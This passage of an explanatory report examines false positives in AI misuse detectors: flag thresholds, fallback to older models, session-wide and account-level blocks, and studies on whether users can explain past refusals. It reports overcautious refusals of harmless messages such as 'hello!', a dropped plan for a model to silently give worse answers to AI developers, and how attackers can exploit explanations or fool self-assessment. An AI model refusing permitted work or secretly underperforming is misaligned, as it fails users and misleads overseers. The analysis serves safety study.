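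The 0.05% is also a rate per query. If refusals were independent, someone who sent 50 queries would have a 2.5% chance of being refused at least once, and someone who sent 200 would have a 9.5% chance. The true figures for most users are probably lower, because refusals tend to fall on the same people, some of whom are attackers. The rate can't be compared directly with the 5% figure for Fable 5, which counts sessions and covers more subjects, including cybersecurity.

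Google's arrangement uses two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the higher one, and sends the rest to a language model. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, though the error bars overlapped, and it cost roughly a fiftieth as much. This arrangement saves more computing power than a second check on every suspicious prompt, but it is riskier for an honest user whose work looks very much like an attack. If the engineer's request scores above the higher threshold, the probe flags it without a check by the language model.

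## What happens to the user after a flag

The harm a false positive does to the engineer depends on what the system does next. It could record the flag and let the session continue, or it could close the engineer's account.

| Response | What an honest user loses |
|---|---|
| Silent logging | Some privacy, because the company may keep the conversation |
| Human review | More privacy, because an employee may read it |
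| Clarifying question | One exchange and the time it takes to explain |
| Switch to a weaker model | Some quality, and sometimes certainty about which model answered |
| Blocked answer | That answer, and possibly every later one in the session |
| Ended session | The session and the context built up in it |
| Restricted or suspended account | Access for all work, including work on other subjects |

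The cost rule lets an operator use a mild response on weaker evidence, but mild responses do less to stop an attack. If the operator only logs the exchange, for example, the attacker still has any answer already given.

### Flags that only the company knows about

Anthropic's self-assessment system, which the company described in October 2026, flags conversations without blocking them. According to Business Today, Claude writes a short assessment right after each reply. An assessment that flags the conversation can include the reason, the type of harm, the priority and whether Claude refused. Users never receive these assessments. The system has been running since June on a large share of Claude's traffic.

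Self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its reported false-positive rate was 1%. The first two figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they would overstate recall if both systems missed the same attacks.

A false positive rate of 1% would be high for a system that blocked people. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. The false flags interrupt nobody because they go into a queue for offline review. However, an attacker who has manipulated the model may also have manipulated its assessment. Anthropic acknowledges that the system can miss deliberate attempts to get around its safeguards, and still relies on other classifiers to block harmful requests in real time.

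Reviewers can dismiss many flags without involving the user. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large review of this kind. An internal setting had turned off the filters and the logging of flags, so Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 were deliberate tests of the model's defences. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

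Knowing who sent the messages therefore explained about 95% of the flags before anyone read a transcript. A public chat service rarely has that much information about its users.

Logging causes problems for some users even when nobody reads the logs. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because it would have had to expose its private questions. An engineer whose employer forbids storing login records externally would have the same problem.

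### An older model answers instead

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. When its classifiers flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that it would tell users each time.

The 5% counts every switch, including correct ones, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Anthropic had also chosen to send most biology and chemistry requests to the older model so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, which means some of the switches that annoyed harmless users weren't classifier errors.

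Outside testers encountered the safeguards more often. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded switches on about 8% of its tasks, and Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. These tests contain far more science than ordinary chat, so they don't contradict the 5%, but they suggest that an average over all users is a poor guide to what a biologist should expect.

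In the same tests, switching models hurt results much less than blocking did. In Vals AI's ranking for GPQA Diamond, the science test mentioned earlier, Fable 5 came 94th when every refusal counted as a failure, but second when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions. Switching hurt results more on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. This comparison is rough because the two groups contained different tasks.

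What happened to a user after a flag depended on the software. Anthropic's own apps switched to a different model automatically. Developers who connected their programs directly to Fable 5 got a refusal instead of an answer unless they had turned on the fallback. Claude Code recorded switches in a separate log entry, so someone who read only the answer could miss that a different model had written it.

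Anthropic planned not to tell users about flags on one subject. Fable 5 would give worse answers, without saying so, to anyone who seemed to be developing an advanced language model. Understanding AI reports that the company dropped this plan within days of the launch, after an outcry from researchers. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic called the plan "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

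The explanation is plausible, but the few false positives that remained would have been very hard to correct. A user who gets a poor answer and doesn't know why can't appeal, so the company never receives the complaint that would reveal the mistake.

Most of the launch complaints date from only a few days of use. Anthropic suspended the model on June 12 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

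### How one flag can disable a session

Chat applications usually resend the earlier conversation to the model with every new message. If flagged text stays in that history, a detector that scores the whole conversation will score that text again each time, even if the new message is harmless.

The login-log session shows how long this can last. Suppose the operator uses Corll's formula with the added category of continuation phrases, so the proxy blocks message 3. The application keeps that message in the history, and the engineer gives up on the original plan and sends short messages such as "OK, go ahead", which match nothing on the list.

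| After message | Score | Result |
|---:|---:|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | Blocked |
| 4 | 0.78 | Blocked |
| 5 | 0.73 | Blocked |
| 6 | 0.70 | Blocked |
| 7 | 0.68 | Allowed |

The score falls only because the formula uses the share of messages that match. A detector that keeps the highest score so far would keep the session flagged. Hu and colleagues' detector would stop receiving the flagged message after 24 more turns, but few people would keep typing into a blocked session for that long.

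In April 2026, PiunikaWeb reported that security researchers using Claude Code had to start over after Claude's safeguards flagged something in a conversation, because the safeguards could then block even a simple follow-up. Many of these researchers were developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Anthropic intended to restrict that work, so the first flag may have been correct under its rules, but the blocks on simple follow-ups were a side effect.

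Users of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, had similar trouble later that month. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, someone building a work scheduler for an assembly line reported that the filter had rejected the message "hello!". Another user's "Go ahead.", which only approved a plan the model had just proposed, failed repeatedly. A Cursor employee explained that Opus 4.7 had stricter cybersecurity safeguards than the previous version, and that the filter sometimes flags harmless messages because it examines the full chat and the codebase.

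That explanation fits the "Go ahead." case well. The user's projects involved credentials and surveillance footage, and the blocks stopped after the user added a paragraph about the purpose of the work. But the explanation comes from Cursor, which doesn't run the filter. Another user in the thread suspected a fault in Cursor itself, because the error appeared when the agent tried to ask a question or open a file. Both explanations could be correct, but for different sessions.

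Starting a new session removes the old messages but may not remove what caused the flag. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that the safeguards on Claude Opus 5, a later model, check everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results and connected tools. If the engineer opens a new session in the same project, the agent may read the flagged file first. However, Opus 5 switches to the older model less often than Fable 5.

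Claude can also end a conversation, which may disrupt the user less than a session that stays open but blocks every message. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations* explains that the user can edit an earlier message and retry, or open a new chat immediately. Editing removes the text that caused the problem. In a blocked session, the user gets no hint that editing would help. Anthropic built the conversation-ending feature mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare, and it isn't a general response to detector flags.

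### Blocks with other causes

A rejected "hello!" doesn't prove that earlier messages are to blame. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a session in which "hello!" was the user's only input and the model had read no files and used no tools. (The title is wrong about the 5%, which covers all switches, not just those triggered by "Hello".) With no earlier conversation, the cause was probably an error in judging that one message, a software fault or something in the application's own instructions. ilSoftware.it reports that observers suspected that Fable 5's safeguards also scored users' chat history and profiles, but Anthropic hadn't published enough detail to confirm this or rule it out.

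One way to investigate is to send the same message in an empty session, with memory off and no files attached:

| Likely cause | Result in the empty session | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation or files | The message goes through | Removing the flagged text, or changing how the detector uses history |
| The message itself | The filter blocks it again | A better classifier or a higher threshold |
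| A written rule for the model | The model declines in its own words | Changing the rule |
| A software fault | The result may vary between attempts | Repairing the software |

The test isn't conclusive, but it would have helped with the reports from game developers in October 2026. *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*, in Tom's Hardware, describes complaints that Claude had refused to replicate a game mechanic or patch a tabletop-style game, and had stopped ordinary work halfway through a project. One user posted an alleged new rule from Claude's instructions, under which Claude should build original games but not recreate existing ones. Anthropic hadn't confirmed the text.

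If the rule is real, Anthropic may have added it after a long project began. That would explain a refusal halfway through the project more simply than a detector that scores whole conversations, even though the refusal looks like the result of one. In that case, changing a detector's threshold would not help.

Other developers said that safeguards had blocked anti-cheat work and security reviews on their own games, which sounds more like the work of a cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic had tightened access to its models' advanced cybersecurity abilities on October 6, but the complaints began more than two weeks later. The cause is unknown, and different developers may have met different restrictions, so these reports are poor evidence about multi-turn detectors.

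### When flags follow the account

OpenAI also switches users to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns developers that if automated detection mistakes their work for misuse, their requests may go to GPT-5.2. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, explains that repeated flags in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can send every request from the account to the weaker model until the user verifies their identity or OpenAI lifts the restriction. According to OpenAI's help pages, the message a user receives depends on the request and on recent account activity, and some versions mention "multiple flags" across the user's conversations.

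Counting flags per account protects people who are flagged once by chance, but it penalizes people whose work regularly resembles an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a company restricts any account with three flags in a month, and each user has 40 sessions. With a false-positive rate of 1% per session and independent errors, about 0.75% of honest users would be restricted each month. With a rate of 10%, 78% would be, so a false-positive rate 10 times as high makes a restriction about 100 times as likely.

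In a later post, Vaughan (2026) counts at least ten substantial complaints about false positives in Codex's public issue tracker between April and July 2026. The flagged work includes routine system administration, maintenance of a local code repository and network defense, which is close to what the engineer does. These complaints can't establish a rate, because nobody knows how many similar users had no trouble. They also don't show whether single messages or whole sessions caused the flags.

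Accounts can also be restricted for reasons unrelated to what the user asked. In the OpenAI forum thread *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a user stuck on a small model had received a warning that someone else might be using the account. Such a restriction looks much like a safety restriction to the user, but a better misuse detector wouldn't fix it.

These cases involve Anthropic and OpenAI, and they don't show whether users of Google's or Microsoft's systems fare better.

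### Can users explain their way out?

Many people respond to a mistaken refusal by explaining what they want. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 14 models. They began with 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one, a student on a marketing course asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media.

For each request, the researchers made a checklist of the harmless information the user needed, with 18 items on average. They then simulated 5,970 conversations of 4 to 12 turns. A script fixed the type of each follow-up, such as an explanation or a complaint, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote it in natural language. One language model checked which items each reply covered, and another rated how harmful the reply was.

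| What the user did | Share of the checklist covered, lowest to highest model |
|---|---:|
| Sent only the original request | 10.5%–37.6% |
| Stated the purpose in the first message | 25.2%–72.1% |
| Followed up without explaining the purpose | 15.3%–49.6% |
| Followed up with at least one explanation | 37.0%–75.2% |

Explanations clearly helped. Thirteen of the models covered more of the checklist after follow-up explanations than when the user had stated the purpose at the start. Zheng and colleagues conclude that building up context over a conversation works better than stating the purpose at once. But an item counted if any reply covered it, and longer conversations contain more replies, so some of that advantage comes from having more chances to cover each item.

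The type of follow-up mattered too. When users explained their purpose without repeating the request, the next reply covered 16.4 percentage points more of the checklist than that model's average reply. When they argued with the refusal or reworded the request, it covered 7.1 points less. Coverage was lowest after neutral remarks such as "I see, okay", at 16.1 points below average. The researchers suggest that models grow more cautious when users disengage, but a simpler explanation is that "I see, okay" doesn't ask for anything.

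The explanations also led to more harmful answers. All the simulated users were honest, but an attacker could type the same words, so the last column gives a rough idea of what a liar could obtain:

| Model | Checklist covered: first reply → after explanations | Conversations with a harmful reply: first reply → after explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% → 49.9% | 7.9% → 12.2% |
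| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% → 65.4% | 4.3% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 57.4% | 18.1% → 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% → 75.2% | 9.4% → 65.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 became much more helpful with little added harm, while Qwen3-Next-80B gave a harmful reply in nearly two thirds of conversations. So explanations don't have to make a model unsafe, but their effect on safety varies greatly between models.

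The study measured refusals by the model, and a separate detector might respond differently. After the engineer explains, the detector still has the flagged request in its input, and it may count the stated purpose as another sign of an attack. The study also didn't test clarifying questions, because its users volunteered their explanations. But its results suggest that asking would often be worth the extra exchange, provided the model uses the answer well.

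### Refusals over 20 turns

An explanation can also lose its effect as a conversation goes on. For *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), Yuan, Nie and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. All the prompts are safe in their scenario, but many sound dangerous outside it. In one scenario, someone learning German wants translations of alarming sentences. The researchers ran the prompts in order on four openly available models and judged the replies by hand.

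All four models complied less in later turns. DeepSeek-R1, the most compliant, fully complied with 70% of the first 5 prompts but only 56% of all 20, which means about 51% of the last 15. Qwen2-VL, the least compliant, fell from just under 40% to 27%.

Missing context seems a likelier explanation for this than suspicion building up over the conversation. The models received the scenario only at the first turn. After that, they received the new prompt and up to four of their own recent replies. By turn 20, the statement that made the prompts harmless was no longer in the input, and the model had to infer it from its earlier replies. When the researchers removed those replies as well, the models generally complied even less.

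The models are old, and the test left out proprietary ones such as Claude and GPT-4. The result is still a useful warning for developers whose applications drop early messages to save space. If the engineer says at the start that the company owns the test server, but the application deletes that message before the replay request, the request looks more suspicious than it is.

### Proving who you are

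An attacker can easily fake an explanation, but an identity check provides evidence from outside the conversation. That evidence matters most for requests that a company blocks on purpose. In July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. Anthropic considers log analysis and debugging benign and calls any blocks on them likely false positives, which occur because it deliberately left a "safety margin" of harmless requests that the classifiers also catch. It considers credential attacks and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) high-risk, and the classifiers should block them until Anthropic has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust.

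The engineer's first three messages are about log analysis. In the fourth, the engineer asks for a script that replays login requests, which a classifier could reasonably treat as a credential attack. Blocking the request would then follow Anthropic's policy, even though the engineer is honest and has permission. Proof of that permission might prevent the block, but a more accurate classifier wouldn't.

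Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, as updated on October 6:

| Level | Work covered | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking for vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations only | Two weeks, currently longer |
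| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure | Organisations only | None |

Individuals must provide a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they follow certain security practices. Everyone enrolled must normally let Anthropic retain data.

This is a fair exchange for an established security team, and two days is a short wait. But the programme leaves out other honest users, including people on the free plan and anyone who lacks an accepted ID or won't provide one. An independent penetration tester can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. A new testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a consultancy must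 apply again before it can serve clients.

The engineer could be stuck too. An administrator has to apply on the company's behalf, and if Anthropic considers message 4 penetration testing, the company needs Red Team Access. An in-house team applying for that access must name its lead, give its approximate size and show certifications or evidence of past work. A company that occasionally tests its own login page may have no certifications or evidence to show.

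Anthropic warns that users may still be blocked from permitted work after they are verified. In an earlier guide, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the company also said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and offered an appeal form. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme likewise gives verified users fewer interruptions, but OpenAI still holds them to its usage policies and offers its more permissive models by invitation only.

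Some checks on verified users are worth keeping because an attacker may qualify for verification. In the case The Next Web reported, Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have been hired by one of its contractors to test the model's defences. The job would have given the attacker a legitimate account that, because of the faulty setting, had no biological-weapons filter.
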